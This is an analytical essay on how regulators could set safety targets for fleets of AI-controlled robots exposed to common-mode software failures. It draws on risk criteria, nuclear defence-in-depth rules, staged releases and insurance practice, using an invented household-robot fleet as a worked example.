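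This is mostly an effect of the fleet's size. The line allows one fatal accident per century, and a fleet of 50 such robots would nearly reach that limit. The ten million cars in TU Delft's textbook example, which kill 100 people a year through technical failures, would exceed it by a factor of 10,000. HSE based its limit on a single place, Canvey, and an activity spread over a whole country will cause more accidents that kill one person than a single site does, even if it endangers each person very little.

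A regulator might correct for fleet size by applying the limit to each place separately, but this would largely hide the trigger's effect. If the fleet were divided among 1,000 housing blocks of ten robots each, a block would have a fatal accident once in 500 years, five times less often than the line allows. The trigger kills at most one person in any block, so it would add 1% to the frequency of single deaths there and have no other effect on the calculation.

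Multiplying the limit by 1,000 doesn't work either. The line becomes 10/N, and at one death the fleet passes, with 1.98 accidents a year against an allowance of ten. It would also pass if an update killed 100 people once every ten years. That allowance makes some sense for 1,000 separate chemical sites, each with its own small chance of disaster, but here one company would get all of it for one piece of software.

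The Dutch national limit is easier to apply to a fleet because it covers an activity in the whole country. It caps the expected deaths plus three standard deviations at 100b. For this fleet the sum is

2 + 3 × √3.98 = 7.98

If the same two deaths a year all happened separately, the result would be 2 + 3 × √2 = 6.24. Moving 1% of the deaths into one night therefore raises it by 28%.

Whether 7.98 is acceptable depends on b, which is higher for risks that people choose. The fleet fails at b = 0.03, the value that reproduces the Dutch line, and passes at any value above 0.08. Somebody who buys a household robot has accepted its risks much as a driver does, which would put b near 1. A child who visits the house has not accepted them, so one value of b can hardly be right for both.

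### One accident or a hundred

All of these results except the Dutch national sum assume that 100 deaths at 100 addresses in one night are one accident. If a regulator counts them as 100 accidents, the fleet averages exactly two single-death accidents a year and its F-N curve ends at one death, so neither the British point nor the Dutch line at N = 100 constrains it. The variance of yearly deaths is still 3.98, because regrouping the deaths doesn't change how many people die in a year.

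There is a case for counting the death at each address as a separate accident. The deaths would not overwhelm any hospital or neighbourhood, and the police in each town would find one death in one home.

The case for counting the deaths as one accident seems stronger. One company made one decision to send the update, and only that company could have prevented the deaths. The Dutch floods and HSE's cross-country pipelines are precedents for counting this way.

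Timing is harder to settle. The NRC's definition of a common-cause failure requires the failures to happen close together, and someone has to decide how close for a fleet. One option is to include only deaths that occur before a careful operator could have stopped the robots. But later deaths caused by a careless operator's delay would then be left out of the large accident, which would make that operator's curve look better. A fixed period, such as 24 hours from the first death, avoids that problem but creates a smaller one, because it can split one accident into two. If the update killed 50 people on Friday and 50 on Sunday, they would count as two accidents with 50 deaths each. The fleet would then have 0.0004 such accidents a year and fail the British test, which it just passes when all 100 people die in one night.

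The accident could also be harder to recognize if the deaths were spread across countries. DJI's vacuum cleaners were in 24 countries, and 100 deaths spread evenly across that many would be about four in each. Unless the countries shared their records, no national regulator would see a death toll near 50.

It could also take weeks to discover that the deaths share a cause. Waymo's engineers had data from all the cars, but they didn't identify the cause of the school-bus incidents until the month after the first known incident. Investigators of 100 household deaths might begin with 100 separate explanations, so a regulator would need to be able to correct the count later.

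### What 20 million robot-hours can show

The fleet's 20 million hours a year provide good evidence about ordinary accidents. In five years the robots would kill about ten people, enough to estimate the rate of single deaths to within roughly a third.

The fleet's operating hours provide very little evidence about events that could trigger failures in every robot at once. When all the robots receive the same update on the same night, that counts as one test of the update, not 10,000. The same applies to a shared heatwave or power cut. The relevant trials are the updates and shared events the fleet has been through, perhaps only a few dozen a year.

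If nights like the invented one happen at random with frequency f, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−fT). To rule out a frequency of one in 5,000 years or higher with 95% confidence, the operator has to wait until that chance falls to 5%:

T = 5,000 × ln 20 ≈ 15,000 fleet-years without an event

With 10,000 robots, the operator accumulates 15,000 robot-years in 18 months. Someone who confused robot-years with fleet-years could announce at that point that the fleet had passed. Even ten years without an event would rule out only frequencies above about once in 3.3 years, and the trigger is 1,500 times rarer than that.

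Counting updates leads to the same conclusion. An operator that sends an update every two weeks will send 260 in ten years. If none of them causes a disaster, the chance of a disaster per update could still be as high as 1.1% at the same level of confidence. The chance assumed for the invented fleet is one in 130,000 per update.

Even this is optimistic, because each update installs different software, so 260 good updates are only indirect evidence about the next one. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, further training with a fleet of only eight robots made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool. The researchers found this by testing the updated policy, and nobody was in danger.

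An improvement in the fleet's average can also hide a decline on one version of the gripper, as *Physical AI* warns. Suppose 9,500 robots have a new gripper and 500 have an old one, and each robot fails at 2% of its tasks. An update cuts the failure rate to 1% with the new gripper and raises it to 10% with the old one. The fleet's average falls from 2% to 1.45%, but the 500 robots with the old gripper fail five times as often as before.

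Smaller shared failures are more common, and an operator could try to extrapolate from them. If an update killed at least one person every two years, and the frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, updates that kill 100 or more would come once in 200 years. If it fell with the square of the deaths, they would come once in 20,000 years. The invented value of 5,000 years lies between the two, and records of small accidents would not show which assumption was right.

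Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about fleets of AI software agents. The two US Federal Reserve economists argue that the shared events behind most of the risk are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability. They prefer to define a bad event and measure how exposed the fleet would be to it, as bank regulators do in stress tests. For household robots, an operator could work out how many machines one update reaches in an hour and how many of them are usually close to a person then. This doesn't provide the frequency that an F-N curve needs, but it shows how far to the right the curve could extend.

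### Shared shocks in a growing fleet

Insurers and banks rely on large numbers to make losses predictable. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this fails for a fleet with a shared model. In their theorem, the harm that agent k causes is

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k

The term ξ_k is agent k's own harm, which is independent of the other agents' harms. J is a shock that hits all the agents at once, with probability p and size M. The factor a_k is how strongly the shock affects agent k, and it averages 1.

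They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, for example in the worst one year out of every 1,000. If 1 − τ is the share of cases that counts as worst, and p is no larger than that share, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

as the fleet grows, where μ is the average of the agents' separate harm. The number of agents doesn't appear in the result. Without the shock, the expected shortfall falls all the way to μ, the ordinary average.

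For the household robots, M is 0.01 deaths per robot, p is 0.0002 and μ is 0.000198. With 1 − τ = 0.001, the formula gives 0.0022 deaths per robot, or 22 per 10,000 robots, compared with an overall average of two. In 5,000 typical years of a very large fleet, the worst thousandth is five years. One of these has the faulty update, with about 102 deaths per 10,000 robots, and the other four have about two each, so the average for the five years is 22.

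The standard deviation shows the same effect. In the table, the trigger kills one person per 100 robots, regardless of fleet size.

| Robots in the fleet | Standard deviation of yearly deaths per 10,000 robots, all deaths independent | The same, with 1% of deaths from the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 1.42 |

With a million robots, the trigger still causes only 1% of the expected deaths, but it accounts for 99% of the variance and would kill 10,000 people in one night. Ordinary deaths, at about 200 a year, would vary so little that the operator's safety record would look very stable.

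The theorem follows from the law of large numbers, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that it resembles older results about loans, where a recession can make many borrowers default together. The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the numbers are illustrative, and the theorem assumes that new agents are as exposed to the shock as the old ones. That assumption would fail if a maker added robots with an unrelated policy.

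They treat a bad update as an accident whose timing doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. Attacks are different because an attacker chooses the target. If taking over 100,000 robots requires no more effort than taking over 1,000, the larger fleet is a more attractive target, and p may rise as the fleet grows.

Using different policies doesn't remove the problem completely. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with different models and independent shocks can still have a risk that doesn't average out if they respond to each other more strongly under stress. For example, delivery robots from five makers might ignore one another on a quiet pavement but all wait for each other in a crowd leaving a stadium.

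Failures can also spread from robot to robot, as the Unitree flaw could have done. If each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. At 0.9, it reaches about ten machines on average. Above one, it can reach a large part of the fleet, and at two, an outbreak that doesn't die out early infects about 80% of it. These figures assume that every machine is equally likely to infect any other. The Unitree flaw worked only at short range, so robots packed into one warehouse would have been much more exposed than the same number in separate homes.

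## How safety targets can account for common-mode software failure

The imaginary household fleet of 10,000 robots kills two people a year on average. Almost all of the expected deaths occur in separate accidents, but 1% come from a faulty update that kills 100 people in one night, on average once in 5,000 years. Regulators could address such an update in at least five ways. They could limit only the average number of deaths, limit large accidents across the whole fleet, set a separate limit on the failure rate from shared causes, require a backup without asking for a probability estimate, or cap the number of robots that one fault can affect. Regulators should probably combine these approaches.

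### An average rate that beats people

The simplest target is an average death rate, per hour or per mile, that is lower than the rate for people doing the same work. Engineers call this a "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German ethics commission, which proposed in 2017 that automated cars be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In the same year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation popularised the view that automated cars should go on sale once they are 10% safer than people. The public may want a larger margin. A 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe.

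Suppose people doing the household robots' work would cause four deaths a year. The fleet passes because it averages two. After only five years, the robots will have killed about ten people, against an expected 20 for human workers. If the robots were no safer than people, the chance of so few deaths would be about 1%. But the fleet would also pass if the faulty update came once every 50 years instead of every 5,000, because the average would be 3.98 deaths a year, still just under four.

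Koopman and Widen object that forecasts of average safety usually assume that failures are random and independent. A defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the maker could withdraw it. They also mentioned the possibility of a large power cut affecting traffic signals. More than a year later, a power cut stopped robotaxis across San Francisco.

An average death rate also doesn't show which people die. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing near a school. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots". They concentrate deaths in one kind of victim rather than in one night, but a shared policy can easily cause both kinds of concentration, because every copy has trouble with the same people and situations.

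The comparison with people is also difficult. Koopman and Widen point out that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous class of road than on the safest. A new car may also owe its good safety record to automatic emergency braking, while its self-driving software makes that record slightly worse. For a household robot that lifts an elderly man out of bed, the comparison could be with a trained carer or with his tired daughter.

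Supporters of the average can reply that any extra condition delays robots that save lives. If the robots halve the number of deaths, each year of delay leads to two preventable deaths, while the faulty update causes an average of one death every 50 years. This argument is strong for anyone who counts every death equally and trusts the figure of 5,000 years. But nobody could verify that figure, and if the true one were 50 years, the update would cause an average of two deaths a year, as many as the delay.

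Koopman would keep the average as one requirement among several. He borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon. Under this approach, a design must reach an acceptable level on every requirement, and a very good result on one can't make up for failing another. His other requirements include obeying the rules of the road and not shifting risk onto any group of road users. A limit on accidents that involve the whole fleet would fit easily among these.

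### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Robotaxi companies already check more than the average collision rate. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves new software. One compares the predicted rate of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a benchmark for human drivers. Another compares the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver at avoiding collisions that other road users start. Others cover cyberattacks, pedestrians and cyclists, traffic rules, and situations with a high potential for injury.

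None of the twelve criteria limits how many cars may fail at the same time. The closest is "impeded progress", which compares the rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving with targets, taking into account the planned size of the deployment. A fleet could still meet a target rate even if many of its cars stopped at once during a blackout. If 800 cars each make two long stops on one evening a year, those 1,600 stops average fewer than five a day over the year.

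Waymo hasn't published its numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the results and makes a recommendation to a safety board, which decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a given release should have passed.

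### A limit on large accidents for the whole fleet

A limit for one chemical site is hard to apply to robots spread over a country, so a regulator could start from a national limit and give each fleet a share. No robot regulator appears to do this yet. The nearest model is the Dutch national limit that Vrijling and colleagues proposed, which with their values allows an accident that kills M people at most 1/M² times a year in the whole country. If a fleet does a fraction q of the country's robot work, measured in hours, its own limit would be

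F(M) ≤ q / M²

The regulator would apply this only to accidents with, say, ten or more deaths, and control smaller ones through individual risk criteria. The result for the faulty update depends on the size of the rest of the industry.

| Fleet's share of national robot work | Allowed frequency of 100 deaths | Fleet's frequency ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | once in 10,000 years | 2 |
| One tenth | once in 100,000 years | 20 |
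| One hundredth | once in 1 million years | 200 |

Under this rule, each policy can meet a looser limit if an industry uses independent policies. If 100 makers each run a fleet like this one, each maker is allowed a 100-death accident once in a million years. If one maker runs a single policy in all million robots, a faulty update would kill 10,000 people, so the limit is once in 100 million years. The single policy has to be 100 times less likely to fail than each of the separate ones. If makers buy the same perception model from one supplier, their fleets would have to count as one fleet for any flaw in that model.

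The rule also has to define an accident. A workable definition would count as one accident all deaths that a single update, server failure or exploited flaw causes within any 72-hour period, wherever they happen. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have long used similar "hours clauses" to decide which storm losses belong to one event, and 72 hours is a common choice for wind. Because the period can start at any time, 50 deaths on Friday and 50 on Sunday would count as one accident with 100 deaths. Deaths spread over months would remain separate accidents, and the regulator would have to detect the flaw behind them from the average rate.

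An operator cannot prove that its fleet meets such a limit. Confirming a frequency of once in 10,000 years would take tens of thousands of years of records, and Evans and Verlander proved that criterion lines also give inconsistent results when fleets merge or split. The limit can still be useful if the regulator starts with the number of people one update could kill. An operator that sends an update every two weeks would have to argue that at most one update in 260,000 is bad enough to kill 100 people, and few engineers would sign that claim. If one update could kill at most ten people, the limit would allow one such update in 2,600, which people could at least discuss. The limit then mainly gives operators a reason to reduce the number of robots that one fault can reach.

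### A separate limit on shared failures

A regulator could instead use a beta factor to divide the allowed failure rate between independent failures and failures with a shared cause. The fleet's two deaths a year equal 10⁻⁷ per robot-hour, and the update accounts for 1% of that, or 10⁻⁹. A rule could allow 10⁻⁷ in total and 10⁻⁹ for shared causes, and this fleet would just meet both limits.

Another version counts each death in a shared failure K times, where K is the number of people who die together. For this fleet the sum is

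1.98 + 100 × 0.02 = 3.98

which is the same as the variance of yearly deaths. If the operator makes the faulty update ten times rarer, the sum falls by 1.8. To get the same reduction from ordinary accidents, it would have to prevent 91% of them.

IEC 61508 applies beta factors only to redundant hardware inside one system. A limit on the shared rate doesn't account for fleet size, because the rate is measured per robot-hour. With a million robots, the update would still cause 10⁻⁹ deaths per robot-hour, but it would kill 10,000 people in one night. The regulator would have to tighten the limit in proportion to fleet size, to 10⁻¹¹ for a million robots.

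The right value for beta is also unclear. NRC's 2026 review of digital failures in nuclear plants summarises an Electric Power Research Institute study of events from 1987 to 2006. Of 49 events in safety systems, 27 (55%) involved a defect present in several redundant channels, but no whole system failed from a common cause in any of the 49. If the events were a random sample, zero out of 49 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 6%. An analyst could therefore defend a beta of 1% or 5%, or even 55% if defects count as failures.

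The one software flaw that might have disabled a whole safety system was in its automatic test feature. Under certain conditions, the flaw could have blocked the signal to inject emergency cooling water, although operators could have started the injection by hand. In the plants' other control systems, which have less strict rules on independence, common defects made up 77 of 273 events (28%). That share was no larger than in the safety systems, but the study still found the other systems more vulnerable to actual common-cause failures because they often shared power supplies and communication links.

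Poor records make the estimate harder. In a preliminary search of another industry database, Idaho National Laboratory found 178 failures that involved software. The cause of 109 was unknown, so nobody can tell whether those failures shared a cause. NRC's review also notes that one recent method relied on a hypothetical range of beta factors, which limits its use in licensing decisions.

Supporters of beta factors can answer that a target needn't be a measurement. A maker could divide its 1% among updates, servers and attacks, so that the engineers responsible for each know their share. This is useful inside a company but much weaker as a legal limit, because an operator that wants to pass can usually find an argument for a smaller beta.

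### Nuclear regulation without a failure probability

American nuclear regulators avoid this argument by not asking how likely a digital common-cause failure is. Their rule is roughly to assume that the software fails and provide a different backup, though it has more exceptions than it used to. The current version is in the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), also known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, but a company may propose another way to meet the regulations.

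Since 1993, the NRC has treated common-mode software failures as "beyond design basis", a category for accidents that seemed too unlikely to design for fully. Engineers must still study them but can use realistic assumptions instead of the most cautious ones. The Commission revised its policy in 2023. *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has four points: find the weaknesses, analyse each possible common-cause failure, show that each is prevented, mitigated or insignificant, and provide independent manual controls.

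The applicant first rates the importance of the system. The system that shuts down the reactor needs a detailed assessment, while a chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one because operators have other ways to cope. The applicant can then address a possible common-cause failure in several ways.

Testing can rule out common-mode software failure only if the tests include every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. That is feasible for a simple device with a few switches. A robot's learned policy could never be tested this exhaustively, because the number of different images that even a tiny camera with 100 × 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce has about 24,000 digits.

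Designers can build the system from parts that work differently, as long as each part can perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share a power supply or memory whose failure would disable the function, or maintenance tools that could damage more than one of them. Many robot fleets would fail this last condition, since one update system usually sends software to everything on the robot.

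A diverse backup outside the system can be equipment that the plant already has or a new system. An operator acting by hand can also serve as the backup if tests show that people can do the task reliably in the time available. The backup has to connect beyond the point where the software fault could interfere.

One way to account for common-mode software failure is to show that the plant would stay within its safety limits even if the failure happened. If the software fails during a disturbance that engineers expect in the plant's life, the release of radiation must not exceed 10% of the guideline dose.

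Since 2023, an applicant can also use a risk calculation to argue that a backup is unnecessary. The cautious version sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and calculates how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is less than one in a million per year, and the increase in large early releases of radiation is less than one in ten million per year, the failure isn't "risk significant" and normal design and testing are enough. This is a demanding test for an important system. If a plant needs an automatic shutdown once a year and the digital system never works, the other ways to prevent core damage must fail less than once in a million times to meet the limit. An applicant may use a probability below 1 if it can justify the number.

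If the failure is risk significant, the applicant must provide a diverse backup unless it can show that other measures are adequate. Separately, the most important safety functions normally need control room displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

A regulator who followed this approach would assume that the household fleet receives the faulty update and ask what would prevent the 100 deaths. One safeguard is a separate circuit in each robot, with its own force sensor, that cuts power to the motors when the robot pushes too hard. Suppose the circuit works 99% of the time.

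| Stop function | Expected deaths per faulty update | How often 100 people die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | once in 5,000 years |
| Fails in 1% of cases, separately in each robot | 1 | practically never |
| A shared flaw disables all of them in 1% of cases | 1 | once in 500,000 years |

The expected deaths are the same in the last two rows, so a test on single robots could not distinguish them. With the shared flaw, the fleet would meet Hong Kong's line for hazardous sites but exceed the Dutch line by a factor of 20. Shared flaws are a realistic worry even in simple equipment. NRC's 2026 review describes a plant that discovered, years after installation, that relays in its emergency generator controls contained software and that this could have made them all fail together.

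One objection to the whole approach is that it never establishes how much protection is enough. In its guidance, the NRC mentions a method that scores the diversity of a system, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it shouldn't be the only justification. A regulator also can't compare the result with the limits for a chemical plant. The NRC could reply that an invented probability wouldn't improve the comparison. Aviation regulators also avoid failure probabilities for software, and the 737 MAX shows that this approach can fail if someone underestimates the consequences of a failure.

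A reactor also has a fairly clear safe state, and a robot may not. A robot that freezes while carrying a patient down the stairs only replaces one danger with another. The NRC does require applicants to consider backups and systems that act at the wrong time. It also warns that a partial response that falsely signals success can be worse than no response, because operators take longer to understand it. In a fleet, a stop command could reach only 9,000 of the 10,000 robots while the operator's screen shows that all have stopped.

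The nuclear rules may soon change again, as NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing in July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would define "beyond design basis event" in the regulations for the first time and let applicants propose risk-based alternatives to fixed criteria. The agency's chairman expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The revision could make it easier to justify a design without a diverse backup, but its effect on digital failures will depend on the final wording and new staff guidance.

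### Caps on how far one fault can spread

Even without knowing how often failures occur, an operator can also reduce the number of robots that fail together. The cheapest way is a staged release. If the household operator sends the faulty update to 1% of its fleet first and catches the fault there, only 100 robots receive it. One in a hundred of those robots kills somebody, so the expected number of deaths is one instead of 100.

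That result requires the operator to notice the fault. With an average of one death among 100 robots, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies in the trial. An operator that watched only for deaths would then send the update to the other 9,900 robots, where it would kill 99 people on average. The operator would be much more likely to catch the fault if it also recorded robots that moved wrongly without hurting anyone. If ten robots malfunction visibly for each one that kills, the chance of seeing no malfunction in the trial falls to about one in 38,000.

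A flaw that causes harm only under rare conditions will usually go undetected in a trial. For example, if the flaw causes harm only in a severe heatwave, which occurs once a year on average, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of coinciding with one.

| Fault and trial | Expected deaths when the fault first causes harm |
|---|---|
| No staged release | 100 |
| Appears on the first night, and the operator notices any malfunction | 1 |
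| Appears on the first night, and the operator notices only deaths | 37 |
| Waits for a trigger that comes once a year, two-week trial | 96 |

If half of the dangerous updates fail on the first night and the operator catches all of those, a 100-death night becomes half as frequent, once in 10,000 years. That frequency meets the British line at 100 deaths, but is still ten times Hong Kong's limit and 1,000 times the Dutch one.

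Companies have strong practical reasons to release updates in stages. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers could no longer start normally. The company later began sending such updates in stages.

Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo also releases new software in stages, across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start. The company sets a maximum number of miles for the fleet, divides the miles among cities according to how well it understands each, and can suspend all or part of the service. A cap on miles reduces the expected harm, but it doesn't limit how many cars are in one district during a power outage. To limit that, an operator would need to cap the number of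 cars in one area that depend on the same server or group of remote staff.

Separate regional servers are one way to limit how many robots fail at once. If ten servers each control 1,000 household robots, a broken server stops only a tenth of the fleet. This benefit is lost if all ten run the same faulty software, or if the other nine take over the broken server's work and become overloaded. NRC's 2026 review describes a case in which a failed communication hub prevented a backup processor from taking over, and the plant's turbine shut down.

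Running different software versions across a fleet can limit how many robots are affected by a flaw that a staged release would miss. Suppose the operator replaces its one policy with ten, each running on 1,000 robots and each receiving its own faulty update once in 5,000 years.

| | One policy | Ten policies with separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per faulty update | 100 | 10 |
| Frequency in the whole fleet | once in 5,000 years | once in 500 years |
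| Expected deaths per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Frequency ÷ British line | 2 | 2 |
| Frequency ÷ Dutch line | 2,000 | 200 |

Dividing the fleet among ten separately developed policies doesn't change the expected deaths. The fleet is no better off against the British line, which has a slope of −1, because accidents are ten times smaller but ten times more frequent. Against the steeper Dutch line, it improves by a factor of ten. The gain would be smaller in practice, since separately developed policies often share faults. If one dangerous fault in five were common to all ten, the fleet would still exceed the Dutch line at 100 deaths by a factor of 400.

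A major advantage of a cap on reach over a limit on frequency is that an inspector can check it. Anyone with access to the update system can count how many robots received a version in the first hour. But the cap doesn't measure how safe the fleet is, since an operator could send out bad software ten times as often and still comply. The cap therefore needs to be paired with a target average rate.

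### The price of diversity

Ten policies are unlikely to be equally good. If the operator keeps its best policy in a tenth of the fleet, and the other nine each cause 10% more ordinary accidents, deaths in separate accidents rise from 1.98 to 2.16 a year. The extra 0.18 deaths are nine times as many as the faulty update causes in an average year. Using ten policies spreads the deaths from the faulty update over more nights but doesn't prevent any of them.

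A regulator who counts every death equally would therefore prefer the single policy to the ten. A regulator who thinks the harm of an accident grows with the square of the deaths would prefer the ten, because the harm from shared faults falls from 2.0 to 0.2. The two choices are equally harmful when harm grows with about the 1.55th power of the deaths. The exponent for Rheinberger's participants was 0.84, so most of them would presumably have kept the single policy.

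Testing also becomes harder with several policies. Suppose the operator can run a million hours of tests, and a dangerous fault appears once in 300,000 hours on average. With one policy, the tests have a 96% chance of finding it. If ten policies share the hours equally, the chance of finding such a fault in a given policy is 28%. Some faults would then remain only because the operator had ten policies to test, so it would be wrong to assume that each is as safe as the original.

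Fixes take longer too, because engineers have to write and check ten of them and because a staged release delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose robots have a known flaw that kills one person a month. A two-week trial of the fix would allow about half a death on average. It would prevent less than a thousandth of a death, because the chance that an update is disastrous is one in 130,000 in the invented fleet. The operator should therefore send the fix to every robot at once unless the chance of disaster is above about one in 200, which it might well be for a fix written overnight.

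The operator can avoid much of this dilemma by first restricting what the robots do and then testing the fix at its normal pace. Waymo did this when one of its cars drove into deep water. An order to stay away from stairs is much simpler than new software for climbing them, so it is less likely to contain a new fault. However, an order that stops every robot where it stands can itself be dangerous.

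On these figures, diversity in the main policy looks like a poor first choice for most fleets. A simple stop function that works differently from the main policy costs less to test and doesn't make the robot worse at its ordinary work. The case for several policies strengthens as a fleet grows, because the extra deaths from worse ordinary performance rise in proportion to the number of robots, while the harm from one shared failure rises with the square of that number if the regulator is averse to disasters.

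### Robot standards

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the workplace built around it. It sets requirements for safety functions such as the emergency stop, and the 2025 edition adds requirements on cybersecurity. Under the related standard ISO 13849, designers also have to score many safety circuits on their protection against common-cause failures. That score covers two channels inside one machine, which might both fail because of heat or a bad power supply, but not separate machines running the same software. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover household robots.

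The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers a much wider range of machines. An independent body must assess any safety component that relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour. Makers must record any safety software installed after a machine is sold and keep each record for five years after the upload. Those records would help investigators discover that deaths in several countries followed the same update. A software change the maker hadn't planned for can also require a new assessment if it creates a new hazard.

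Neither document limits how many machines may receive an update at once or how many may fail together. Both are designed to establish that a machine or a model is safe, so a maker with ten robots faces essentially the same technical requirements as a maker with a million. China's new standard for automated driving applies only to road vehicles.

### How insurers treat linked losses

Insurers call the danger of many linked claims "accumulation risk", and they mostly control it by limiting what they will pay. Liability policies commonly cap payouts per event and per year, and many treat all claims with the same cause as one event. For a robot fleet, such a clause could leave 100 families sharing an amount the insurer intended for a single accident.

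Insurers exclude some linked losses altogether. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required the insurers in its market to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Insurers have begun to treat AI similarly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to do so. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could cover a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

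The household fleet shows why insurers find this difficult. If each death costs $10 million, the separate accidents cost $19.8 million a year, and the faulty update costs $200,000 a year on average. A premium based on averages would rise by only 1% to cover the update, but the insurer might have to pay $1 billion after a single night. Keeping that much capital ready at 5% a year would cost $50 million annually, or 250 times the expected loss from the update. An insurer with many unrelated risks can use the same capital to cover all of them, but this stops working if its other customers' robots run the same control policy.

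An insurer is more likely to offer the maker a policy with a limit of, say, $50 million. The policy would cover 5% of the harm from the faulty update, and the maker would owe the rest, if it stayed in business. The premium would give the maker little reason to prevent the faulty update, because the insurer would lose the same $50 million whether the update killed five people or 100. A regulator could correct this by requiring the maker to show that it can pay for the largest accident one update could cause. The maker could then save money by sending each update to fewer robots at a time.
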